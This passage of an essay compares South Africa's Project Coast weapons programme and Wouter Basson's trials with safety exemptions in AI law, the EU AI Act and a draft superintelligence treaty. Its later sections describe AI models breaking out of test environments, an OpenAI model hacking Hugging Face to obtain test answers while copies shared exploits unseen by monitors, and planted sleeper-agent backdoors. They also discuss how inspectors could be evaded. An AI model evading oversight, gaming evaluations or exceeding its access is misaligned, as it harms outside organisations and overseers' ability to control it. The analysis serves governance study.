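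Ignorance would also explain much of the silence. Most of the SADF's own senior officers did not know about Project Coast, and no treaty barred South Africa from holding chemical weapons at the time. The Cold War explanation also fits the early 1980s better than the early 1990s. Cuban troops had left Angola by May 1991, yet the protests came almost three years later. By then, the prospect of unemployed weapons scientists and a new government may have mattered more than anything RRL had done. Dated intelligence assessments from the United States or Britain would settle when those governments knew, but none is public.

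### De Klerk and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission

James (2026), in *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme*, writes that De Klerk, as the new president, was shocked to learn of the programme and suspended those involved. De Klerk did act, but "shocked" needs some qualification because Basson briefed him on the programme in 1990, more than two years before De Klerk forced 23 officers into early retirement. Those retirements followed an inquiry into covert military operations in general, and the SADF immediately rehired Basson to close the project. In his meeting with the ambassadors, De Klerk still defended the programme as justified.

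The TRC went further in its 1998 final report, although it had no power to convict anyone. It could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed political crimes, but Basson did not apply. The commission found that Basson had directed and co-ordinated the programme. It called the military command, and Knobel above all, grossly negligent for approving large sums for work they did not understand. It also found that Knobel had known about the murder weapons and failed to act on what he was told.

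The TRC's finding of negligence means that commanders should have known what RRL was doing. This contradicts the official line, which blamed the scientists alone, but it does not establish the strongest accusation against the generals, that they ordered the poisonings. The TRC made its findings on a balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court uses, and it had heard only 11 witnesses on the programme.

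### The criminal trial

Basson's trial opened in October 1999 with 67 charges, including murder, conspiracy, fraud and drug offences. Within two weeks, Judge Willie Hartzenberg had dismissed six charges of conspiracy to commit crimes outside South Africa, including one that covered about 200 deaths in Namibia. He ruled that a South African court could not try such charges, and also relied on an amnesty issued in Namibia in 1989. The prosecution called 153 witnesses on the rest, and the defence called only Basson, who testified for 40 days. On 11 April 2002, Hartzenberg acquitted him on every remaining charge.

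Many of the fraud charges depended on whether Basson had spent the SADF's money on the project or on himself. Prosecutors traced the money through more than 100 companies, whose assets included a cottage near Windsor Castle, a Belgian golf club and an executive jet. Basson said the companies belonged to foreign backers, including a Libyan intelligence agent, an East German spy and a Russian. He said they were part of an international network that helped him obtain materials, and that the SADF had used their companies for its own purposes. He produced no document or other witness to confirm this. The two generals who he said had approved the arrangement were dead. The East German disputed his account, but the defence rejected the prosecution's request to call him as a witness.

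Hartzenberg accepted Basson's version. Gould doubts it, but a South African court may not convict an accused person whose story could reasonably be true, even if he cannot prove it. The prosecution had to show that the foreign backers did not exist, which was difficult because the alleged network was secret and spanned several countries.

The judge also accepted that Basson had bought four tonnes of BZ, a powerful incapacitant, from a Hong Kong front company in 1992. Basson said the military had loaded BZ into grenades, mortar bombs and artillery shells. But Delta G's scientists all denied working on such quantities, neither Knobel nor the project's auditor knew of the deal, and no documents supported it. If the court was right, South Africa was arming itself with a new chemical weapon months before it signed the treaty banning such weapons. This evidence helped to clear Basson of fraud,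 but it also makes the defensive account of Project Coast less believable.

### What an acquittal establishes

Basson's acquittal means that the prosecution failed to prove specific charges against him beyond reasonable doubt. It protects him from another trial on the same charges. It also deserves weight as evidence, because Hartzenberg spent more than two years hearing witnesses whom defence lawyers could cross-examine, which the TRC could not match. Anyone who still claims that Basson supplied the drugs used to kill SWAPO prisoners has to explain why their evidence is better than the evidence the court rejected.

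But Hartzenberg believed the soldiers who confessed to the killings, so his verdict did not establish that the killings were invented. It also did not clear other members of the programme, who were not on trial. He did not have to decide whether South Africa had broken the BWC. A general could have violated the treaty by approving RRL's work without committing any of the crimes Basson was charged with, and RRL could have been making weapons for murder even if Basson was innocent of murder himself.

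Hartzenberg had reasonable doubt at trial about who tried to kill Chikane, but the policemen's guilty pleas in 2007 removed that doubt. The pleas do not make his ruling legally wrong, because a judge can decide only on the evidence presented.

### The appeals

The state asked for a retrial and lost in the Supreme Court of Appeal in 2003. Prosecutors then turned to the Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court, which ruled in September 2005 that Hartzenberg should not have dismissed the charges about crimes abroad, because South African courts could try people who had conspired in South Africa to commit them. The court rejected the state's complaint that the judge had been biased.

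The ruling allowed prosecutors to charge Basson again over the Namibian deaths, but they chose not to. Hartzenberg had already heard the evidence about those deaths while trying the other charges, and had disbelieved the witnesses who linked Basson to them. A second court would have heard largely the same witnesses. *Twenty years an accused*, a scholarly article on Basson's cases, says the state's appeals had "limited success".

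James (2026), in *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable*, blames the outcome on "legal missteps, political caution, and evidentiary hurdles". The NPA is the National Prosecuting Authority, and Thabo Mbeki was president throughout the trial and appeals. The evidentiary hurdles are easy to confirm, because documents were missing and many key witnesses were confessed killers with an interest in blaming someone else. Political caution is harder to separate from an ordinary judgement that a second trial would fail.

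### The medical council's case

Basson also faced the Health Professions Council of South Africa, which can strike doctors off its register. Unlike the criminal court, the council had to decide whether he had behaved unprofessionally, even if he had committed no crime. The complaints dated from about 2000, and the inquiry began in 2007. Venter (2026), in *Why HPCSA wants Dr Wouter Basson hauled before disciplinary hearing*, reports that the main witness against him conceded under cross-examination that Basson's conduct had not been unethical. The council took about a year to find another witness.

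In December 2013 a disciplinary panel found Basson guilty, though accounts differ on whether it upheld two charges or four. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, lists the accusations as making and supplying drugs for kidnappings, providing suicide pills and arming mortars with tear gas. Basson has argued that he acted as a soldier under orders and that none of this involved a patient. By that argument, medical ethics would not apply to a doctor who uses medical knowledge to help kidnappers, as long as the victim is not his patient.

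The panel never imposed a penalty. Basson asked members to step down for bias, and a long dispute followed over whether he could take the matter to court before the council's process ended. The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in *Basson v Hugo & others* (2018). In March 2019 Judge Sulet Potterill ruled that two of the panel's three members should have withdrawn. While they were still deciding his case, their medical association had supported a petition about how the council should punish him.

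The council appealed and lost. According to Legalbrief's *Basson wins again*, the Constitutional Court saw no reasonable prospect of success. These rulings concerned the fairness of the panel and did not decide whether Basson's conduct had been ethical.

The council appointed a new committee in 2023 and set a hearing for September 2024. After several postponements, Basson was due to plead on 11 April 2025, according to the health minister's account in MedicalBrief, a South African medical newsletter. On 9 April, Basson asked the High Court to stop the case permanently. News reports still mention the 2013 guilty finding, but the plan for him to plead again indicates that the new committee has to decide the charges afresh.

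Basson told the court that the events were 40 to 45 years old and that he needed to get on with his life. The council replied that the delay was not its fault because much of it came from the dispute over the panel. In early 2026 the High Court in Pretoria dismissed his application. Venter reported in *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings* that the court found too little evidence that continuing would harm his case and left the decision to the council. Basson, a practising cardiologist who turned 76 in July, therefore still faces the inquiry.

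### The public argument in 2026

While that case was pending, Basson agreed to give his own account of Project Coast on stage in Pretoria on 4 September 2026. Pillay reports in *AfriForum Event Featuring Wouter Basson Sells Out* that the event sold out the 380-seat theatre of AfriForum, an organisation that campaigns for Afrikaners' interests.

The protests were mainly written statements. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre, a human rights group, objected in *SALC condemns platforming of “Dr Death” and Project Coast abuses* (2026) that the event appeared to celebrate Basson and ignore the victims. It said the alleged conduct might amount to war crimes or crimes against humanity "if established in appropriate proceedings". The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a left-wing party, expressed "disgust" at AfriForum for hosting him.

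The ANC in Gauteng, the province that includes Pretoria, also criticised AfriForum. AfriForum's chief executive, Kallie Kriel, accused the party of lying and defended hiring out the theatre, according to Briefly News' *AfriForum Hits Back at ANC Over Wouter Basson Event Row*. Renting someone a hall is different from organising his talk, but AfriForum still chose whom to rent to.

Later that month the *Daily Maverick*, a South African news site, began a series of opinion articles on the programme by Wilmot James, an academic and former member of parliament, with Brendan Beng and Andrea Uhlig. The articles treat Project Coast as an example of how not to dismantle a weapons programme, as well as how not to build one. The record of the sales, the missing cultures and Basson's re-employment supports this view. *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (James, Beng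 and Uhlig, 2026) argues that South Africa has since rebuilt its biological security around peaceful science, but that new threats call for stronger national and regional oversight.

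## What AI rules and treaty proposals exempt as safety research

Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) contain a safety exemption, a clause that permits otherwise restricted work when its purpose is safety, defence or evaluation. This is much like Project Coast's defensive mandate. Safety exemptions can take three forms, which differ mainly in who decides whether the work qualifies.

- A *scope exclusion* puts an activity outside the law altogether. The people doing the work judge for themselves whether they qualify, and the regulator may never hear about it.
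- A *permitted class* of research is an exception to a ban that otherwise stays in force. A regulator usually decides what belongs in the class and can attach conditions, such as monitoring.
- An *evaluator's permission* lets a particular body, such as a government testing institute, do things that others may not.

### The European Union's exclusions

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It distinguishes an AI model, which is the trained software, from an AI system, which is a product built around a model. Its Article 2, which the EU amended in July 2026, contains three exclusions that could cover safety work.

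| What the Act excludes | Applies to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Systems | Civilian uses of the same system stay under the Act |
| Products made and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Systems and models | Any other purpose ends the exclusion |
| "Any research, testing or development activity" before a product goes on the market or into service | Systems and models | Testing in real-world conditions stays under the Act |

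None of these clauses mentions safety. The exclusion for work before release protects a company that only wants a more powerful model as much as one looking for faults. It depends on when the work is done, whereas the general purpose criterion in the weapons treaties depends on what the holder intends.

Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, presents the research exclusions as a way to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. It also says that researchers should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards", but the officials who enforce the Act have no obvious way to check this because the Act doesn't cover the research.

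The exclusion for pure science may protect fewer people than its wording suggests. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that AI researchers may become liable under the Act by publishing models and code with their papers, as they routinely do. The Act excludes many systems released under open-source licences, which should reduce that risk. Still, an academic who shares a small model could face more legal risk than a company that keeps a much stronger one private.

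The EU AI Act's defence exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. *Recital 24* justifies it partly by the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and partly by the special nature of defence policy, which is subject to international law. But the exclusion refers only to AI systems, so as worded, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU would still have to meet the Act's obligations for that model even if an army was among its customers.

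The EU has also created a much narrower exemption of the permitted-class kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Testing a system's safeguards requires trying to get past them, and the tester may succeed. The regulation's preamble therefore says that the ban on abuse material should not prevent legitimate evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The sole purpose of the testing must be "assessing the system's compliance with the prohibition". The testing must also be lawful under national law, so a tester might have a defence in one member state and none in another.

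The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through experts it appoints. This is the closest the Act comes to giving evaluators permission, but it is a right of access, because the Act doesn't stop other people from testing models.

### The draft agreement against premature superintelligence

A ban on dangerous AI research would need a more explicit exemption, since safety researchers would otherwise have to stop work too. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and think it could cause human extinction. No government has adopted the draft,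 and the researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. It measures computation in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations the training takes.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing |
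| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would have applied to models that already existed when the draft appeared, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for "activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and anything else its director-general considers safe. Members of the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, could veto these exceptions. An exception could create a presumption of approval for a training run in the middle band, or allow one above the ban threshold, under the technical body's oversight. A team with permission for a safety evaluation could therefore train a larger model than anyone else was allowed to. The clause does not define "safety evaluation", so much would depend on the director-general's judgement.

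Limits on computation would not be enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. Article VIII of their draft therefore restricts research as well. It applies to work that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify, and it lists four examples:

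- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- ways of spreading training across sites to avoid monitoring;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and made it available to the division for review. Nobody could do prohibited research, or help others do it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Researchers could ask the division how it would classify a project. The director-general could change the boundary between the two categories immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it.

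Article VIII has no category for safety research. It leaves work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, unrestricted and regulates everything else according to its likely effect on AI's general abilities. A safety study could therefore be unrestricted, controlled or prohibited, regardless of the researchers' intent. Unlike a test of motive, this approach would prevent anyone from getting permission just by describing a project as safety work. But effects are hard to predict. For example, a technique that makes a model's reasoning easier for people to follow might also improve that reasoning.

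The division could do harm by prohibiting too much alignment research, which studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, or by allowing too much. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be an established field of alignment research with years of success, so the halt might never end if the division prohibited too much of this work. If it allowed too much, researchers might keep making AI more capable while trying to make it safe.

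### How inspectors would check, and what they could miss

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) covers how governments could tell whether others were obeying such a treaty. It lists 28 possible mechanisms: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for watching organisations known to be capable of banned research, five for checking what AI chips are doing, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

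Known organisations, such as the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, would declare themselves and accept monitoring. They would register their plans for controlled research before starting it and submit the results before publishing them. An AI reviewer would read their code and experiment logs. To protect trade secrets, it would report only what was relevant to the treaty. Full-time auditors could work on site, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.

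Registration would also make it harder to claim ignorance. If a banned project were discovered, either the authorities had wrongly approved it or someone had bypassed registration. But reviewers would have to predict where a line of research might lead, which Scher considers inherently difficult. Inspectors would also need to know that the automated review ran every time and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

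Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most reliable ways to find undeclared projects. Governments could pay informants, as the American financial regulator does by giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. They could also interview scientists and search premises at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) already gives its members a right to demand such inspections, but none has ever used it.

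Small experiments would be the easiest to hide. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind the AI models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. It found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of chip widely used for AI. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that size. The 2025 draft requires governments to declare only clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Researchers could therefore do a good deal of banned work on equipment that nobody had to declare.

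A secret project would become harder to hide as it grew. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at scale, which takes more chips and is easier to detect. If they wanted to use a large declared cluster for the final training, inspectors could examine their code for unfamiliar methods. This check would not work against a government with a large data centre that nobody else knew about, which Scher calls the most difficult challenge. That challenge would become more serious once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but few scientists, leaving fewer people who could be interviewed or might become informants.

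The paper deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban. Inspectors could use its mechanisms to see what a team had done, but they would need a definition from elsewhere to decide whether that counted as permitted safety research. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the same powers for political repression, or apply them so clumsily that they stopped legitimate research.

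### Why safety work can resemble what is restricted

Even a good definition would be hard to apply, because some safety work looks much like misuse. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester learns that the safeguard worked but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. To find that out, testers have to get the model to help, so they may switch off the safeguards, give it hacking tools and many attempts, or train it further on the task.

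Inspectors enforcing a treaty would face the same difficulty. Scher suggests that an agreement might bar models that score too well on tests of AI research. To check a model properly, inspectors would probably have to train it further on such research and see how good it became, so they might have to produce, under controlled conditions, the ability the treaty was meant to prevent. Even then they could not be sure they had found the model's limit, because nobody yet has a reliable way to establish one. The 2025 draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, so a very thorough tester might need one of its exceptions.

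Suppose a government testing institute wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computers. It builds a simulated company network, switches off the model's safeguards and lets the model attack the network with nobody defending it.

If the model got in, the institute would have strong evidence of what the model can do under favourable conditions, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with it against a company that was watching its network. The result could still help the developer decide what safeguards the model needs before release.

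Someone who saw only the computer logs would have trouble telling this test from a rehearsal for a real attack. The model, the missing safeguards and the methods could all be the same. The two would differ in matters such as who ran the test, whether the network was simulated and what happened to the results. Any new way of breaking in that the model found during the test might also be useful to an attacker.

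Some safety researchers go further and create the fault they want to study. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove such hidden behaviour, and found that it often did not. If they had waited for the fault to appear by itself, they could not have been sure it was there, but planting it meant building a model that sabotages its users' software. Article VIII of the 2025 draft would probably allow a small study like this, because a planted fault does not make a model more capable in general. A rule against building deceptive models would need an explicit exception for such studies.

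### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, left the test environments of two companies and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

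OpenAI's case is the better documented. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and the model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Several copies had been using an internal software tool as a message board, where they posted working exploits for other copies to reuse. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and staff discovered it roughly two months later, after the unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. They cleared the board and closed the gaps that had made it possible, but a copy still running rebuilt it within two days. The copies then resumed sharing exploits and eventually got into Hugging Face.

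These were tests of unreleased models, so the EU's research exclusion became important. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office had gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

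Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission had not announced any by 6 December. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

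#### Does the research exclusion cover the escapes?

Some lawyers argue that the exclusion puts both incidents outside the Act. They have a good case, because the exclusion covers "any" testing before release, with no exception for tests that go wrong. Küsters reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI's duty to report. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but only for models already on the market, and the model involved was unreleased.

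People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, even though they happened during internal research. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, but it is hard to explain how that duty applies to a model that the exclusion seems to exempt.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may come under the Act even if its developer never releases it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. The argument is stronger if a company uses such a model for everyday work rather than only studying it. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. However, that definition covers systems, not models,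 and only use within the EU, so it may not apply to a model OpenAI ran in the United States.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to collect data. One could also argue that a model attacking a real website falls under this rule because it is no longer in a laboratory. But an accidental escape fits that definition badly, since OpenAI did not intend its model to attack Hugging Face.

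On the wording alone, the companies have the better argument for excluding the tests themselves, though neither the Commission nor a court has yet ruled on it. If that argument prevailed, the AI Office would have no clear right to be told about the next escape. The research would still have to comply with other EU law, such as the rules on personal data.

Küsters calls this gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. The public knows about the Hugging Face incident largely because the companies involved chose to disclose it. Küsters proposes that the Commission explain how developers should report serious incidents that occur during such tests. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

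## Whether an AI safety exemption could repeat Project Coast

Researchers already use the BWC as a warning for AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a collection of case studies on what AI governance can learn from security agreements, notes that no formal international organisation oversees the convention. Its main example of cheating is Biopreparat, a Soviet complex that employed more than 50,000 people and stayed secret for many years. That comparison is mostly about the lack of inspectors. Project Coast adds a different problem, because its officers had permission for some of their work and used it to cover the rest. Applying this history to safety exemptions goes further than the case studies, so the argument below is an inference from the South African record.

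The argument has these steps:

1. Whether work qualifies for a safety exemption depends on its purpose.
2. Outsiders cannot tell the purpose from the technical work.
3. The organisation that claims the exemption controls the evidence of its purpose.
4. It can defend keeping that evidence secret as necessary.
5. Prohibited work can therefore shelter under the exemption.

An AI safety exemption could repeat Project Coast, but whether one does depends partly on who would gain from it. In South Africa, Special Forces wanted covert poisons before Project Coast existed. An AI company could profit from a model stronger than its rivals are allowed to train, and a government might want such a model for its own hackers.

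### Does the exemption depend on purpose?

Project Coast carried out offensive weapons work under a defensive mandate. The BWC allowed South Africa to hold pathogens for protective work, and NTI (2025) calls the treaty's general purpose criterion an "intentionally broad definition focused on hostile intent".

AI rules vary more. The draft treaty on superintelligence has an exception for safety evaluations, and the EU has an allowance for testing safeguards against abuse material. Both depend on purpose. But the EU's exclusion for work before release depends on timing, and the draft treaty's research rules depend on how far the work would advance AI.

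If a rule judges a project by its effects, a developer gains nothing by calling the project defensive. Developers who rely on the EU's timing rule don't need a cover story, because the rule also protects ordinary commercial research. The argument that an exemption could repeat Project Coast therefore fits exemptions for evaluation best.

### Can outsiders tell the purpose from the work?

An inspector at RRL would sometimes have been unsure whether the work was offensive, because some of its research on poisons and toxins could also have led to treatments or animal vaccines. The purpose was hard to see in the early experiments but became obvious once the research had led to finished products such as poisoned chocolate.

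AI work may never reach such a revealing stage, because the same model can be used both to test a dangerous ability and to exercise it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute told the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The people affected could not have learned from what the model did to their systems that it was part of a test.

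Technical design could make the difference easier to see. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists opacity and dual use among the reasons AI is hard to verify. It also cites Hickey, who draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to argue that future inspectors will need permitted and restricted AI systems to be technically distinguishable. One way might be to let an evaluation model run only on certain chips. Scher discusses limiting chips to approved models, but warns that the closest precedent is copy protection for films and software, which has a poor track record.

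Outsiders could to some extent tell the purpose of Project Coast from the work itself, but this is harder with AI. In both cases, they can learn more about the purpose from who receives the product than from how it was made.

### Who controls the evidence?

Wouter Basson prepared the management committee's papers and wrote the letter refusing to give Vice-Admiral Murray the committee's minutes, so a supervisor who relied on the documents was relying on Basson.

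AI companies also write the first account of their own work. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these accounts. Its reviews concern the risk from a company's models rather than claims to an exemption, but the reviewers are in much the same position as someone checking such a claim, since most of what they need belongs to the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly covered misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public.

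Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

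The public would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was, with no way to find out otherwise. Other BWC members had the same difficulty with South Africa's 1995 declaration.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's report. They could see what the company had hidden from the public but not what it had left out of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although it did neither and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Project Coast's management committee had similarly depended on its project officer's documents, but unlike the committee, METR's reviewers understood the subject and published their doubts.

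METR has since gained more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the staff's risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

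Anthropic removed nothing from the review of its own report, but it removed most of the key evidence from the deeper study. Although greater access made that study's judgement better informed, the redactions made it harder for the public to check. This matters because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The extra access still led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

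Outside reviewers can also catch simple mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Nobody on Project Coast's management committee had an independent source of evidence like that.

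Preparing for a reviewer can also turn up something the company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a staff search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While assembling material for METR, staff discovered relevant transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

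An AI company has less complete control of the evidence than Basson had. Its computers automatically record far more than RRL's scientists wrote down, and some companies let outsiders examine evidence. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. But a company abusing an exemption would have good reason not to take part in such a study.

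### Is the secrecy necessary?

Sanctions gave the SADF good reason to hide Project Coast's payments and suppliers, but not to keep a security-cleared toxicologist from reading RRL's research reports.

AI developers also have good reasons for secrecy. A test may reveal a new way to break into computers, which nobody should publish before the owners have fixed the fault. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November study were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information protects Anthropic's business, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could also support it on safety grounds. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one mattered more.

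Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly. Publishing the evidence would let outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Nobody outside Project Coast could judge its auditor this way. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

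Reasons that justify keeping something from the public often don't justify keeping it from an independent reviewer. Prohibited work can hide under a safety exemption only if the exemption's holder can keep out the reviewer as well. Basson could, because the committee accepted his advice against an independent audit. A company working under one of the EU's research exclusions might not have to refuse anyone, because the regulator has no clear right to ask about the research.

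### An invented laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory, Larkfield, operates under the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It receives an exception to train one model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP "for evaluation", to find out whether a model of that size could carry out serious cyberattacks. The registered plan allows another 2 × 10²³ FLOP for testing. Larkfield must keep the model on site and send the results to the treaty's technical body and to companies that build safeguards.

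After three months, Larkfield's parent company decides that the model would make a good programming assistant for its customers. Nobody amends the plan, and the project is still called an evaluation. Several records could expose the change.

Larkfield's electricity use can show whether it did more computing than it planned. Suppose it has 2,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they can do roughly 7 × 10²² a day, so the whole plan should take about 46 days. If the electricity meter shows that the chips ran at full power for 100 days in the first half-year, Larkfield has to explain the other 54. In that time the chips could do about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than enough to train a second model of the same size.

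*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check of this kind. Inspectors would confirm that the laboratory had described its declared work accurately, then use measurements such as power consumption to see whether that work accounted for all the computing. Baker and colleagues caution that laboratories could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further. These measurements would also not detect the simplest abuse, in which the parent company takes the finished model and runs it somewhere else.

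Under the plan, only Larkfield's evaluators should have access to the model. If accounts belonging to the parent company's sales engineers appear in the log, the purpose has probably changed, whatever the project is called. RRL's equivalent record was Immelman's 1989 sales list, but no outsider had a copy, so outsiders learned nothing from it until years later.

A log of this kind is useful only if Larkfield cannot rewrite it. The model is a set of files that would fit on a portable drive, and copying them leaves the originals in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Scher mentions one partial remedy, a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code that inspectors could audit later. An outside body could hold a similar ledger of everyone who opened or copied the model, though it would miss any copy made by bypassing the system.

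An inspector should check whether the evaluation produced any protective result. By the end of the test period, Larkfield should have produced a report on what the model could do. It might also have helped a company improve a safeguard or postpone a release. If it has done none of these things, the inspector should ask what the evaluation was for. A finding that the model was harmless would be enough, because honest tests often find nothing alarming.

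A real result would not clear Larkfield, however. RRL's scientists developed genuine animal vaccines while the company was supplying poisons. Similarly, the parent company could publish a respectable evaluation and also sell the model.

Evaluators want to know the most a model can do. They have little reason to make it cheaper to run or more pleasant to talk to, but both matter to paying customers. Larkfield's code and experiment logs would show whether its staff designed the later experiments to test a model's limits or to make it more appealing to customers. RRL's interest in untraceable poisons similarly pointed to an offensive purpose.

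Access records are the best evidence if the parent company takes the finished model, and computing records are better if it trains a new one. All this evidence depends on the registered plan being specific. If the plan had said only "safety research", Larkfield could have described all these activities as part of it.

### How the two cases differ

#### Project Coast hid instead of claiming an exemption

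While RRL was operating, South Africa never asked other BWC members to accept it as a defensive laboratory, and in 1985 foreign governments did not officially know that it existed. A laboratory that applies for an exception under the draft treaty would at least reveal its existence.

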